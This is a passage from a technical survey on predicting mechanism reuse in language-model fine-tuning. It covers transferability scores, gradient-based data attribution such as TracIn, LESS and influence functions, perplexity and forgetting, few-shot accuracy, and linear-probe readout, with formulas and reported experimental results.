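A high k-NN or LEEP score is evidence that a simple rule on top of the frozen model could solve the task. Even if reusing the pretrained features would be enough, fine-tuning may still change them, because it continues to make changes that reduce the loss. On Zu and colleagues' colon images, for instance, full fine-tuning beat the best model with frozen layers. k-NN and LEEP scores also don't depend on the fine-tuning learning rate, which affected how much of the old mechanism survived in Jain and colleagues' letter-counting models.

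A low score is no better as evidence against reuse. Most estimators use only the last layer's features, which may have discarded information that earlier layers still hold. Singh, Hess and Vanschoren (2025), in *Occam's model*, point out another problem, which is that small changes to the features during fine-tuning can greatly change how well a classifier works. Instead of fitting a classifier, they add up the average distances between examples of different classes:

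$$\mathrm{INT} = \sum_{a \neq b} \frac{1}{n_a n_b} \sum_{i:\, y_i = a}\; \sum_{j:\, y_j = b} \lVert x_i - x_j \rVert$$

where $x_i$ is the feature vector of example $i$ and $n_a$ is the number of examples in class $a$. The aim is to estimate how close the features are to a form that is easy to classify. As written, the score would double if a model's features were all twice as large, though the classes would be no easier to separate. A good score of this kind would be more useful for predicting accuracy after fine-tuning, but it would reward features that need changing along with features that are ready to reuse.

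Researchers could learn more about reuse by computing k-NN accuracy at every layer and subtracting the accuracy of the same architecture with random weights. Layers where the difference is large are worth searching for components that the new task might use. For box tracking in LLaMA-7B, the labels would have to be the correct object's position in the list, since the objects change from prompt to prompt. If activations at the last token grouped by this position, the position information would have reached that token, but k-NN accuracy would not identify the position-transmitter heads that moved it there.

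A method like TuneAhead could also predict reuse directly if the result it predicted were the share of accuracy that the base model's circuit achieves on its own after fine-tuning. This would take one circuit search in the base model and one extra evaluation per run, which is little compute compared with 1,300 fine-tuning runs. It would only work for tasks the base model can already do, because otherwise there is no working circuit to find.

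## Gradient similarity between fine-tuning data and pretraining data

Transferability estimators compare a new task with a model's frozen features, but a researcher can also compare the task with the data that produced those features. Suppose someone fine-tunes LLaMA-7B on arithmetic, and its pretraining data included pages of worked sums. If the gradients for such a page and a fine-tuning example point in the same direction, both texts would change the weights in similar ways, and the model may already have learned some of what the new task requires. The scores below keep the gradients' signs, which Fisher embeddings discard.

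### Comparing the texts alone

Comparing texts directly takes much less compute than comparing gradients. In *Data Similarity is Not Enough to Explain Language Model Performance*, Yauney, Reif and Mimno (2023) tested the common assumption that models do better on tasks whose text resembles their pretraining corpus. They compared tasks from BIG-bench Lite, a varied collection of language-model tests, with two large corpora, C4 and the Pile. Their six measures included differences in word-pair frequency, the similarity of text embeddings, and a language model's perplexity on the task. They correlated each measure with performance for five combinations of model and prompting, and none of the 30 correlations was significant after correction for the number of tests. The strongest (−0.67, p = 0.005, for one instruction-tuned model) had the expected sign, so with so few tasks the study may have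 missed a real effect.

Text similarity did track performance when Yauney and colleagues translated the same task into several languages. Pythia-6.9B, which was trained mostly on English, was best at sorting forum posts by topic in English and did worse in languages that differed more from its pretraining corpus. When the task was instead to judge whether a post was written before or after noon, accuracy fell to chance although the text was nearly as similar to the corpus, so text similarity did not capture the difference between the tasks.

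### TracIn

A gradient depends on the text, the required answer and the model's current weights. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, used gradients to estimate how much training on one example $z$ lowers the loss on another example $z'$. Their method, TracIn, starts from a single training step. A step on $z$ changes the weights by $-\eta_t \nabla\ell(\Phi_t, z)$, where $\ell$ is the loss on one example. If the step is small, the loss on $z'$ falls by approximately

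$$\ell(\Phi_t, z') - \ell(\Phi_{t+1}, z') \approx \eta_t\, \nabla\ell(\Phi_t, z) \cdot \nabla\ell(\Phi_t, z')$$

Suppose a model has two weights, and the gradient of its loss is $(2, -1)$ on a pretraining document and $(1, -1)$ on a fine-tuning example. The dot product is 3, so a gradient descent step on the document with a learning rate of 0.01 lowers the loss on the example by about 0.03. If the dot product were negative, the step would raise the loss on the example.

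Adding up these estimates over every step that used $z$ would require replaying the whole training run. Garima and colleagues instead use $k$ checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training:

$$\mathrm{TracIn}(z, z') = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i\, \nabla\ell(\Phi_i, z) \cdot \nabla\ell(\Phi_i, z')$$

For a small network that recognises handwritten digits, the estimated change in loss at each step had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual change. Using only a few checkpoints is less accurate, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also warns. A single checkpoint from the middle of training matched the full sum better than the last one did, because the loss flattens and the gradients shrink late in training. If a developer releases only the final weights, a researcher has to use this less informative last checkpoint.

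### LESS and random projections

Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, adapted TracIn to choose data for instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on instructions paired with good responses. Their method takes a handful of examples of a target skill and looks for training examples that should lower the loss on them. For a training example $z$ and a target example $z'$, the score is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \bar\eta_i \cos\big(\nabla\ell(\Phi_i, z'),\, \Gamma(z, \Phi_i)\big)$$

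where $\bar\eta_i$ is the average learning rate in epoch $i$ and $\Gamma$ is the step that the Adam optimiser would take on $z$. Xia and colleagues use the cosine because each example's loss is an average over its tokens, and examples with short responses tend to have larger gradients. With the plain dot product, the method favoured short examples, and the resulting models did markedly worse.

The checkpoints in this sum depend on the training data, which has not been selected yet. Xia and colleagues therefore first train LoRA matrices for four epochs on a random 5% of the data and use the checkpoints from that run. With LoRA, each example's gradient for Llama-2-7B also has less than 2% as many entries as the full model has parameters, but that is still many millions.

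A random projection compresses them further. Xia and colleagues multiply each gradient $g$ by a fixed matrix $\Pi$ whose entries are 1 or −1 at random, which leaves 8,192 numbers:

$$\tilde g = \Pi^\top g$$

Each of these numbers is the sum of all the gradient's entries with random signs. When two gradients are projected the same way, the products of entries for different weights cancel on average, and only the products for the same weight add up. The average of the 8,192 products of corresponding numbers therefore estimates the original dot product. For two unrelated gradients of length 1, the typical error is about $1/\sqrt{8192} \approx 0.011$. Projected gradients for a pool of 270,000 examples take about nine gigabytes per checkpoint, and a researcher can reuse them for every new target.

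Xia and colleagues keep the highest-scoring 5% of the pool. Training on this selection often worked better than training on the whole pool. They also report that LESS finds examples with the same kind of reasoning as the target, while other methods tend to match language or topic.

### Influence functions and the vanishing average

Influence functions estimate what would happen if a document had counted slightly more in training. If training has reached a minimum, the weights settle where the gradients of all the documents balance, and giving document $x$ extra weight shifts that point. The effect on a quantity $f$, such as the log-probability of a particular answer, is proportional to

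$$\mathcal I_f(x) = -\nabla f(\Phi)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla\ell(\Phi, x)$$

$H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Dividing by it gives more weight to directions in which the loss is flat, because a small push moves the weights further in those directions. For a large model, $H$ has too many entries to compute, so researchers approximate it. Garima and colleagues object that large models rarely reach a precise minimum in training, and that removing one of two identical documents would change almost nothing even if the pair mattered a lot.

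The minimum also rules out the most obvious relatedness score, the similarity between a fine-tuning example's gradient and the average gradient of the pretraining data. At a minimum of the pretraining loss,

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla\ell(\Phi_0, x_i) = 0$$

so the dot product of the average with any fine-tuning gradient is zero, however related the new task is. Real base models stop before a minimum, but the average gradient is still small, and its direction may depend mostly on which documents are in the sample.

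Near a minimum of the pretraining loss, the average gradient over the corpus is close to zero, but the gradients of individual documents need not be. For example, the gradients $(3, 1)$ and $(-3, -1)$ average to zero, though each has a clear direction. Researchers therefore compare fine-tuning examples with single documents or with subsets of the corpus. Documents that would help a fine-tuning example are balanced by documents that would hurt it, so finding some strongly aligned documents is not by itself evidence of relatedness, and researchers need to look at which documents they are.

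### Answer format and task content

The claim that gradients pick out reasoning skills is hard to test on ordinary benchmarks, because benchmarks of similar skills often share a format. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, varied the two separately. They took five benchmarks, covering trivia (TriviaQA), reading comprehension (SQuAD), school mathematics (GSM8K), science questions (ARC-Challenge) and predicting the output of code (CRUXEval). They rewrote the questions of each benchmark in seven answer formats of three kinds:

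- two-way judgements (True/False or Yes/No)
- a choice among four options (labelled A–D, 1–4, W–Z or a–d)
- a structured answer in JSON, a standard data format.

This gave 35 datasets, and they used 64 examples from each. For every example, they computed the gradient of the loss on the answer tokens and compressed it to 16,384 numbers with a random projection. They left out the embedding and unembedding weights so that two datasets wouldn't look similar just because their answers used the same words. To compare two datasets, they averaged the cosine similarity between the compressed gradients over all pairs of examples, one from each dataset.

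These averages need a correction for noise. Kim and colleagues model each example's gradient as a direction common to its dataset plus independent noise. The coherence $c_A$ of dataset $A$ is the average cosine between two different examples in it. Noise lowers the cosine between datasets $A$ and $B$ by a factor of $\sqrt{c_A c_B}$, so they divide by that factor:

$$\tilde c(A, B) = \frac{\hat c(A, B)}{\sqrt{c_A c_B}}$$

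If the raw cosine is 0.08 and both coherences are 0.2, the corrected value is $0.08 / \sqrt{0.2 \times 0.2} = 0.4$. This value is the similarity between the gradient directions common to each dataset as a whole. Individual examples from the two datasets still have nearly unrelated gradients, which matters for a method that ranks examples one at a time.

| What the two datasets share | Example | Corrected cosine |
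|---|---|---|
| Answer format | Mathematics and science, both with options A–D | about 0.4 |
| Benchmark | Mathematics with options A–D and mathematics in JSON | about 0 |
| Neither | Mathematics with options A–D and trivia in JSON | −0.001 on average |

The results are averages over eight models from four families. The pattern also held across models from 1 to 13 billion parameters, and at checkpoints from the start of pretraining to instruction tuning. Among the 280 pairs of datasets that shared neither a benchmark nor a format type, the largest value was 0.03, so 0.4 is far above the noise.

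Kim and colleagues then examined the data that LESS had selected for three targets. The pool contained no examples from the target benchmarks, but each selection overrepresented the target's format. For MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, single-letter answers were 3.7 times as common as in the pool. For BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, step-by-step answers were 2.4 times as common, and for TydiQA, a question-answering benchmark in nine languages, short answers were 1.9 times as common. The increase in letter answers was small in absolute terms, from 0.9% of the pool to about 3% of the MMLU selection. Long answers changed more, falling from 68% of the pool to about 14% of that selection.

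Kim and colleagues accept that LESS improves benchmark scores, since practice in the right format often does, but they dispute the interpretation that it finds shared skills. Their measure could miss some shared content, because it averages over 4,096 pairs of examples, of which at most 64 contain the same question in two formats. If answering a particular question pushed the weights the same way in both formats, the other pairs would obscure the effect. The measure detects a gradient direction common to all of a benchmark's questions, which should exist for arithmetic but may hardly exist for trivia.

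Noisy gradients also make a result in *GRADIENTSPACE* (Sridharan, Ravikumar and colleagues, 2025) harder to interpret. For 500 pairs of sentences, the paper compared the cosine similarity of the sentences' embeddings with that of their LoRA gradients in Llama-2-7B, and found little correlation. It concludes that similar inputs don't teach a model similar things. But if two examples from the same dataset usually have nearly unrelated gradients, we should expect a weak correlation across individual pairs even when the underlying gradient directions agree.

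An example's text may contain much of what determines its gradient ranking. *Influcoder* (Kachler, Sileo and Denis, 2026) trains a small text encoder to reproduce the rankings that LoRA gradients give. The paper reports that the encoder scores examples 35 times faster and remains competitive on two practical tasks. If the gradient rankings partly reflect answer format, the encoder's rankings presumably do too.

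### Procedural documents in pretraining

Kim and colleagues compared fine-tuning examples with one another, not with pretraining documents. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) used influence functions to score five million pretraining documents against 80 questions for each of two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Half the questions required a fact, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and half required a short calculation, such as the slope of a line between two points.

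If a model answers calculation questions by a general procedure, the same documents should help with many questions of the same type. For each pair of questions, Ruis and colleagues correlated the scores of all five million documents. The scores correlated positively for most pairs of calculation questions of the same type, but mostly did not correlate for factual questions or for calculations of different types. With five million documents, even a tiny correlation would be statistically significant, so the size of the correlation matters more than its p-value. The correlation was largest for the slope questions in the 35-billion-parameter model.

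They also inspected the highest-scoring documents. For the smaller model, the answer appeared in the top 500 documents for 55% of factual questions but only 7.4% of calculations. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and 0%. Documents showing how to calculate a slope, in code or mathematical notation, appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger.

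Shared format could also explain the correlation, since the slope questions look alike and so do their answers. Ruis and colleagues repeated the experiment with questions that looked similar but required no reasoning, and mostly found no correlation. They acknowledge that the layout of the reasoning steps accounts for some of the original correlation. Unlike Kim and colleagues, they did not rewrite the same calculations in several answer formats, so it is unknown how much of the correlation would remain if the format changed.

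The two studies can both be right. Kim and colleagues measured the gradients of very short answers, where much of the loss may come from the form of the answer, while Ruis and colleagues used whole worked solutions. Influence functions also adjust the gradients by the Hessian, which a plain cosine does not. When Ruis and colleagues removed the fine-tuning documents that influence functions ranked highest and retrained the model, accuracy fell further than when they removed the same number at random or by gradient similarity.

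They scored only a sample of the pretraining data, so they may have missed rare but important documents. They also calculated influence only through the MLP blocks and treated attention as fixed. If fine-tuning reused attention heads like the 72 that track boxes in LLaMA-7B, this method would not show which documents had trained them.

### Testing attribution by retraining

A direct test is to retrain a model on different subsets of the corpus and compare the results with the predictions. *GRASP* (Min, Chen and Li, 2026) did this with a 50-million-parameter model and a 10-billion-token pool. The average rank correlation between predicted and actual results on five benchmarks was 0.051 for BM25, a standard word-matching method, 0.174 for TracIn, and 0.361 for the paper's own method.

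TracIn scores each document separately, so the predicted value of a subset is just the sum of its documents' scores. Min and colleagues subtract a penalty for redundancy. If $g_e$ is the target's gradient, $u_i$ the update that document $i$ causes and $w_i$ its weight, the improvement from a set $T$ is at least

$$\eta \sum_{i \in T} w_i\, g_e \cdot u_i \;-\; \frac{\beta \eta^2}{2}\,\Big\lVert \sum_{i \in T} w_i u_i \Big\rVert^2$$

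where $\beta$ limits how sharply the target loss can curve. Ten copies of a well-aligned document make the first term ten times larger and the second a hundred times larger, so the tenth copy adds much less than the first. In practice, the method approximates the updates using only the output layer and tunes the size of the penalty on separate tasks, which leaves most of the network out of the comparison. Even the best method predicts the results of retraining only moderately well.

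Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, train the base model briefly on a text it has generated, once to make the text more likely and once to make it less likely, and measure how the loss on training documents changes. For a single small step, TracIn's approximation gives the same dot product whether the model trains on the generated text or on the document. The procedure could also measure how training on a fine-tuning example changes the loss on pretraining documents, without computing a gradient for each document.

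Surface features distort the attribution of pretraining documents too. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty et al., 2026) describes an attempt by other researchers to trace toxic output in a small Pythia model. Removing the 10% of documents with the highest influence scores reduced toxicity by 10% at most, because common function words and odd tokens in harmless text had scored highly alongside toxic passages. Subtracting the gradients of non-toxic text and then penalising only the tokens that still scored highly reduced toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10.

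The same kind of subtraction can isolate a skill. In *Interpretability of Language Models via Task Spaces*, Weber, Jumelet and colleagues (2024) took pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks", and subtracted one sentence's gradient from the other's, which removes most of what the two have in common. They did this for 67 grammatical patterns in three models of up to 203 million parameters, then fine-tuned the models on each pattern and tested them on all the others.

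The cosine between two patterns' gradient differences correlated at about 0.7 with the transfer between them. The share of strongly affected weights that two patterns had in common was a weaker predictor (0.39 in the largest model), because two patterns can change the same weights in opposite directions. The cosine's high correlation is partly expected, since the dot product of two gradients approximates the effect of a small training step and these runs lasted at most 20 steps.

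### Aligned gradients and unchanged mechanisms

A gradient describes a change to the weights that would lower the loss. If a pretraining document and a fine-tuning example have aligned gradients at the base model's weights, the same change would lower the loss on both. That change may build a mechanism the model lacks, so alignment can be high even when there is no existing mechanism to reuse.

Gradient similarity can also miss mechanism reuse, which is the more serious problem. When a model already solves a task confidently and correctly with an existing mechanism, its output error is small, so the task produces almost no gradient. A fine-tuning task that needed no changes to the model would therefore have a gradient dot product near zero with every pretraining document and would look unrelated to all of them.

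Cosine similarity ignores the size of the gradients, which can make the scores misleading. When the model gets an example almost entirely right, the remaining gradient reflects whatever is still slightly wrong. On box prompts that LLaMA-7B answers confidently, that could be the punctuation. The cosine would then measure similarity in punctuation, and a high score would count as much as one for a task the model cannot do. Anyone using these scores should also check the gradient's length, which tends to be small when the base model's loss is low.

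Even the length of a gradient is ambiguous when it is averaged over a whole dataset. Suppose a model has learned only to guess among the seven objects in the box prompts with equal probability. Gradients from different prompts push the model towards different objects and may largely cancel, so the average can be small even though the model cannot track boxes.

TracIn partly addresses this problem by summing over checkpoints. At an early checkpoint, before the model could track boxes, the box prompts would have large gradients, and a document that helped the model learn to track them could align strongly with those gradients. This alignment would have faded by the last checkpoint. A large early contribution followed by a small late one would be better evidence than alignment at the final weights that pretraining had built something the new task can use. However, it would show only that the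 document lowered the loss on the box prompts, which could have happened through any of the model's components.

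## Base-model loss, few-shot performance and linear readout

Gradients nearly vanish on tasks that a base model already does well, so testing the base model on the new task before fine-tuning is more direct. Researchers can measure the probability the model gives to the fine-tuning text, its accuracy when the prompt contains a few worked examples, or how accurately a linear map extracts the required information from its activations. Each measurement needs only the base model and some target examples, and takes much less compute than fine-tuning.

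### Perplexity

The total loss on a text grows with its length, so researchers usually average it over the $N$ tokens. The exponential of this average is called perplexity:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P_{\Phi_0}(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 1 means that the model predicts every token with certainty. For a single token, perplexity is one divided by the probability the model gives the token. A model that guesses uniformly among the seven objects in a box prompt has a perplexity of 7 on the object's name.

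Fine-tuning on low-perplexity text should change the weights less, because small output errors produce small gradients. If the model assigns probability $p$ to the correct token, the gradient of the loss with respect to that token's raw output score is $p - 1$. The gradient is −0.05 at $p = 0.95$ and −0.9 at $p = 0.1$, 18 times as large in magnitude.

Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning*, tested whether low-perplexity text also causes less forgetting. They used LoRA to fine-tune Llama 3 8B Instruct, a Meta chat model, on Python exercises (MBPP) or competition mathematics (MATH). They kept the problems the same and varied the solutions. Some models trained on the datasets' original solutions, some on the chat model's rewrites of them, and some on solutions the chat model wrote itself, after the researchers removed wrong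 ones. The table shows the average relative change in score on tasks outside the fine-tuning data, such as science questions and database queries.

| Solutions used for fine-tuning | MBPP perplexity | Change on other tasks | MATH perplexity | Change on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.83 | −34.7% | 2.45 | −14.1% |
| Rewritten by the model | 1.69 | −5.3% | 2.11 | −1.1% |
| Written by the model | 1.16 | +3.1% | 1.34 | +0.3% |
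| Original, unlikely tokens masked | – | −0.2% | – | −0.3% |

For the masked version, Wu and colleagues trained on the original solutions but ignored the loss on every token with a perplexity above 2.5 (a probability below 0.4). This excluded about 20% to 24% of the tokens and prevented nearly all of the forgetting. They attribute the improvement to smaller weight updates. Results were similar for the smaller Gemma 2 2B. Training on the original solutions lowered its scores on other tasks by 37% to 38%, while training on the masked ones changed them by between +0.4% and −2.9%.

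Average perplexity ranks the three kinds of solution correctly on both datasets, but it poorly predicts how much a model will forget. The rewritten MATH solutions had almost the same average perplexity as the originals, yet caused less than a tenth of the forgetting. Perplexity varied much more among the rewritten solutions, so a few very unlikely ones may have raised their average.

All versions of the training data covered the same problems, so the base model could reuse the same mechanisms for each version. Perplexity differed because the wording differed. Perplexity is therefore a promising predictor of forgetting but a doubtful measure of how closely a task matches what the model can already do.

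### Format, length and memorised text

One MATH problem asks for the sum of the reciprocals of a quadratic's roots. The roots are $a$ and $b$ in the original solution and $r_1$ and $r_2$ in the model's own solution, which also cites Vieta's formulas by name. The algebra is the same, but the model assigns low probability to more of the tokens in the original solution. An unusual answer format, such as JSON, can raise the loss in the same way without making the problem harder.

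Averaging the loss over a long text can hide a failure on the part that matters. Suppose a model gives probability 0.95 to each of 49 tokens in a worked solution and 0.05 to the final answer. The perplexity of the whole solution is 1.12, which looks excellent, but the perplexity of the answer alone is 20. If the fine-tuning data contained only the answers, the task would appear very hard for the same model. Summing the loss instead of averaging it creates a different problem, because long texts then have a high loss even if the model predicts each token well.

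A low loss can also come from memorised text. If a page of worked sums appeared many times in the pretraining data, the model may predict the answers without calculating them. Changing the numbers would expose this, since a memorised answer would then be wrong. Prakash and colleagues avoid the problem in their box prompts by combining objects and labels at random.

Researchers can remove much of this distortion by comparing the loss on two prompts that differ only in the fact that determines the answer. If $y$ is the correct answer to the prompt $x$, and $x'$ is the altered prompt, the score is

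$$\Delta = \log P_{\Phi_0}(y \mid x) - \log P_{\Phi_0}(y \mid x')$$

For example, $x$ could put the apple in Box F and $x'$ in Box Q, with both prompts ending in "Box F contains the". A model that guesses gives "apple" the same probability in both cases, so $\Delta = 0$. A model that gives it 0.70 for $x$ and 0.05 for $x'$ has $\Delta = \ln 14 \approx 2.6$. Wording and format contribute little to the difference because the prompts share them. A high value is good evidence that the base model can do the task, though fine-tuning could still replace the mechanism.

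### Equal losses and unequal forgetting

Two models with the same loss on a task can respond very differently to further training. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) pretrained 135-million-parameter models on about 10 billion tokens of web text. They mixed part of a music dataset into the pretraining text of some models, then trained every model on the music data until its loss stopped improving. They then fine-tuned all the models on chemistry text.

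After the music training, the models had nearly the same loss on music, however much of it they had seen during pretraining. After the chemistry training, those that had seen more music during pretraining had forgotten less of it. Feng and colleagues then fixed the total amount of music each model saw and varied only how much of it came during pretraining. Models that saw more music during pretraining had a worse loss on music before the chemistry training but a better one afterwards, so ranking the models by the earlier loss gave the wrong order for the later one. Mixing data into pretraining also reduced forgetting in models with one billion parameters.

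They explain this with a linear network that has two layers and computes $W_1 W_2 x$. Each feature of the network is a singular value of the product $W_1W_2$. In the simplest case, a feature has strength $s = ab$, where $a$ is its weight in one layer and $b$ its weight in the other. If the target strength is $s^*$, the gradients of the squared error are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} \propto (ab - s^*)\,b, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} \propto (ab - s^*)\,a$$

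If $a$ and $b$ are both zero, the gradients are also zero, and further training cannot create the feature. A network that saw no music in pretraining has no features specific to music. It can lower its loss on music only by changing features that other tasks share, and later training on chemistry overwrites those changes.

Suppose music makes up a share $\alpha$ of the pretraining data, and a music feature has strength $\beta$ in the music task. Its effective strength in pretraining is $\alpha\beta$, so the network learns the feature if $\alpha\beta$ is large enough. Chemistry data does not activate this feature, so later training on chemistry does not change it.

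In this theory, two networks can have similar losses on music even if one has features reserved for music and the other uses shared features, so the loss alone doesn't distinguish them. It is less certain that language models behave this way, because their weights are never exactly zero and the language-model experiments compare losses, not features.

### Few-shot accuracy

The solved examples in a few-shot prompt show the model the answer format, which removes one of the problems with loss. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) compared few-shot prompting with fine-tuning on 23 difficult tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, using three sizes of Google's Gemma-2 model. The table gives average accuracy with 30 solved examples per task and with all available examples, about 150 for most tasks.

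| Method | Examples | 2 billion parameters | 9 billion | 27 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompting | 30 | 37.2% | 57.1% | 64.6% |
| Fine-tuning | 30 | 27.3% | 52.8% | 62.6% |
| Both | 30 | 55.3% | 68.7% | 72.3% |
| Few-shot prompting | all | 37.6% | 56.6% | 64.2% |
| Fine-tuning | all | 50.7% | 69.7% | 72.6% |
| Both | all | 67.5% | 78.7% | 81.8% |

The three models rank in the same order by few-shot accuracy and by accuracy after fine-tuning, but they also rank in that order by size. Few-shot accuracy did not predict how much fine-tuning would add. With all the examples, fine-tuning beat prompting by 13.1 points in both the smallest and the middle model, although their few-shot accuracies were 19 points apart. The results are averages over 23 tasks, so they don't show whether the tasks with the highest few-shot accuracy gained more from fine-tuning.

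Bornschein and colleagues combined the two methods by fine-tuning each model on prompts that contained solved examples and supplying such examples again at test time. With only 30 examples, this raised the smallest model's accuracy from 37.2% to 55.3%. Part of the gain may have come from learning to use the examples in the prompt, in which case the original few-shot score underestimated what the small model could do.

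Few-shot accuracy also doesn't measure how quickly a model learns from training. Bornschein and colleagues chose their training settings by a procedure that could fill this gap. It tests the model on each new example before training on it, and adds up the losses:

$$-\log p(x_1, \dots, x_n) = -\sum_{i=0}^{n-1} \log p(x_{i+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_i)$$

Suppose one model's losses on four successive examples are 2.0, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, and another's are 2.0, 1.8, 1.6 and 1.5. Both have the same base-model loss on the first example, but their totals are 2.7 and 6.9. The first model probably needed to learn much less, perhaps because pretraining had already given it most of the mechanism. But a model could improve just as fast by learning a simple wrapper, so the total would need the same checks as any other evidence of reuse.

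### Why failure under prompting is weak evidence

A base model can fail a few-shot test even though it contains a mechanism useful for the task. It may follow the wrong rule because the examples fit several, or it may compute the right quantity but be unable to express it in the required form. For example, the position-detector heads in LLaMA-7B find the correct object's position in the list, but the model could still fail if the prompt asked for that position as a number. Fine-tuning might then need to change only the last step. Jain and colleagues' letter-counting models also gave wrong answers while an old ability survived under a small wrapper.

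Good performance under prompting is better evidence that a useful mechanism exists, provided the answers are not memorised. But fine-tuning may not use that mechanism. For example, the model may learn a shortcut that works only on the fine-tuning data, as the letter counters did.

### Reading stored facts with a linear map

Linear readout applies a linear probe to the base model's activations instead of using the model's answers. Mehri and Schütze (2026) used this method in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* to predict which stored facts a model can build on.

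The researchers began with relations that the model could have learned in pretraining, such as the continent of a place, and gave each answer a random animal label. Europe might become "crab" and Asia "zebra". They fine-tuned the model on places and their labels, such as Paris and "crab", without mentioning continents, and tested it on places left out of training. The training data doesn't link Munich with "crab", so the model can label Munich reliably only by using something it learned in pretraining about what Munich and Paris have in common.

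The experiment covered 70 relations, such as companies' headquarters and the elevation of towns, and eleven open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Each relation had at least five possible answers and 25 training subjects. Mehri and Schütze updated all the weights and showed each fact 80 times, in four wordings. Every model reached perfect accuracy on the training subjects. The test used a fifth wording, and the score weighted each possible answer equally so that common answers did not count more than rare ones.

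They took two measurements before fine-tuning. Recall is the base model's accuracy on the original question, such as "Paris is located in", when it chooses among the relation's answers. What they call Pre-linearity comes from the activation vector $h$ at the last token of the subject's name. They reduced this vector to 16 numbers,

$$z_k = \frac{v_k^\top (h - \mu)}{\sigma_k}$$

where $\mu$ is the average activation, $v_k$ is the direction with the $k$-th largest variance and $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation along it. The probe then predicts the answer from $\mathrm{softmax}(Wz + b)$. Ten-fold cross-validation ensured that the probe predicted each subject's answer without having seen it, and the researchers chose the layer separately within each fold's training data. Pre-linearity is the probe's accuracy minus the accuracy of always giving the most common answer.

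Within each model, the correlation between Pre-linearity and generalisation across the 70 relations was between 0.87 and 0.92 (median 0.90). It remained between 0.70 and 0.82 after Mehri and Schütze controlled for Recall, the number of answers, the number of training subjects and how often the subjects occur in a large pretraining corpus. In one model, labels from 13 other categories, such as artefacts, gave correlations between 0.91 and 0.93.

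Recall predicted generalisation less well, with a correlation of 0.63 to 0.74 that fell to 0.40 to 0.58 after controlling for Pre-linearity. A model can therefore answer questions about a relation correctly and still fail to build a new relation on it; Mehri and Schütze call such facts inert.

The strong correlation is less surprising given that a linear classifier treats labels only as names for groups, so it learns "crab" as easily as "Europe". Pre-linearity therefore measures how well a linear classifier would do on the new task with the base model frozen. It resembles the transferability estimators, but it uses the best layer and the subject's own token instead of the final output. A researcher could therefore compute it from the new labels without knowing which old relation they follow.

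### The same readout across pretraining seeds

Comparing many models on one task is a harder test. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained 278 small transformers that differed only in their random seed, which set the initial weights and the order of the data. The models were trained on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The cities were identified only by code numbers, so each model had to learn a map from the statements.

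They then fine-tuned every model to calculate the angle between two line segments, each joining a pair of cities. The four cities in each training example came from the same group, either the Americas or the rest of the world. The test examples mixed cities from both groups, and an answer counted as correct if it was within 10 degrees of the true angle. Random guessing scores 0.06, and always giving the most common angle scores 0.10.

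The models' final pretraining losses were all within a 5% band, but their test scores after fine-tuning ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Only 15 models scored 0.30 or more, and 216 scored no more than 0.205, a threshold that Yang and Park set just above the scores of models without a common map. Accuracy on new examples within the two groups was much higher, with a median of 0.89, and was a poor indicator of failure.

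All 278 models performed at chance on the angle task before fine-tuning, so zero-shot accuracy (accuracy without examples in the prompt) could not identify the good ones. To measure linear readout, Yang and Park gave each pretrained model 2,500 angle problems and fitted a linear map from its activations at the equals sign to the cosine and sine of the answer. The table compares this readout with other measurements of the pretrained models. For the best tenth of models by each measure, the last column gives the share that scored at least 0.30.

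| Measure | Correlation with test score | Good models in the best tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | −0.41 | 7% |
| Geometric summaries of the cities' representations | 0.16 or less in size | 8–12% |
| Linear readout of the answer | 0.32 | 26% |
| No selection | – | 5.4% |

Pretraining loss has the highest correlation but is almost useless for finding good models, because it separates the many poor ones only slightly. The readout is better at finding them, although it ranked 8 of the 15 good models outside its top tenth. With so few good models, the difference between 7% and 26% could be noise. The geometric summaries included the spread of the representations over different directions and the distance between the two groups' centres.

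The readout's correlation rose to 0.64 when Yang and Park limited how far fine-tuning could change the model's representations. They added a penalty to the loss,

$$\lambda \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_x \lVert h_5(x; \theta) - h_5(x; \theta_{\text{ref}}) \rVert^2$$

where $h_5$ is the activation after the fifth of the six layers and $\theta_{\text{ref}}$ is a recent copy of the model's own weights, which they updated at intervals. Without the penalty, models with poor representations could still learn the training examples by reorganising themselves. A measurement of the base model becomes less informative as fine-tuning changes more of what it measured.

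### Why one correlation is so much stronger

Mehri and Schütze compared relations within one model, and some relations are much easier to read out than others. Yang and Park compared copies of one model on one task, where most copies failed and their scores differed little. A narrow range of outcomes like this usually lowers a correlation.

Random variation in fine-tuning explains only a small part of the gap. When Yang and Park fine-tuned 43 randomly chosen models ten times each, the pretraining seed accounted for 74% of the variance in test scores. A perfect predictor of each model's average score would then correlate at about $\sqrt{0.74} \approx 0.86$ with the score from a single run, far above 0.32.

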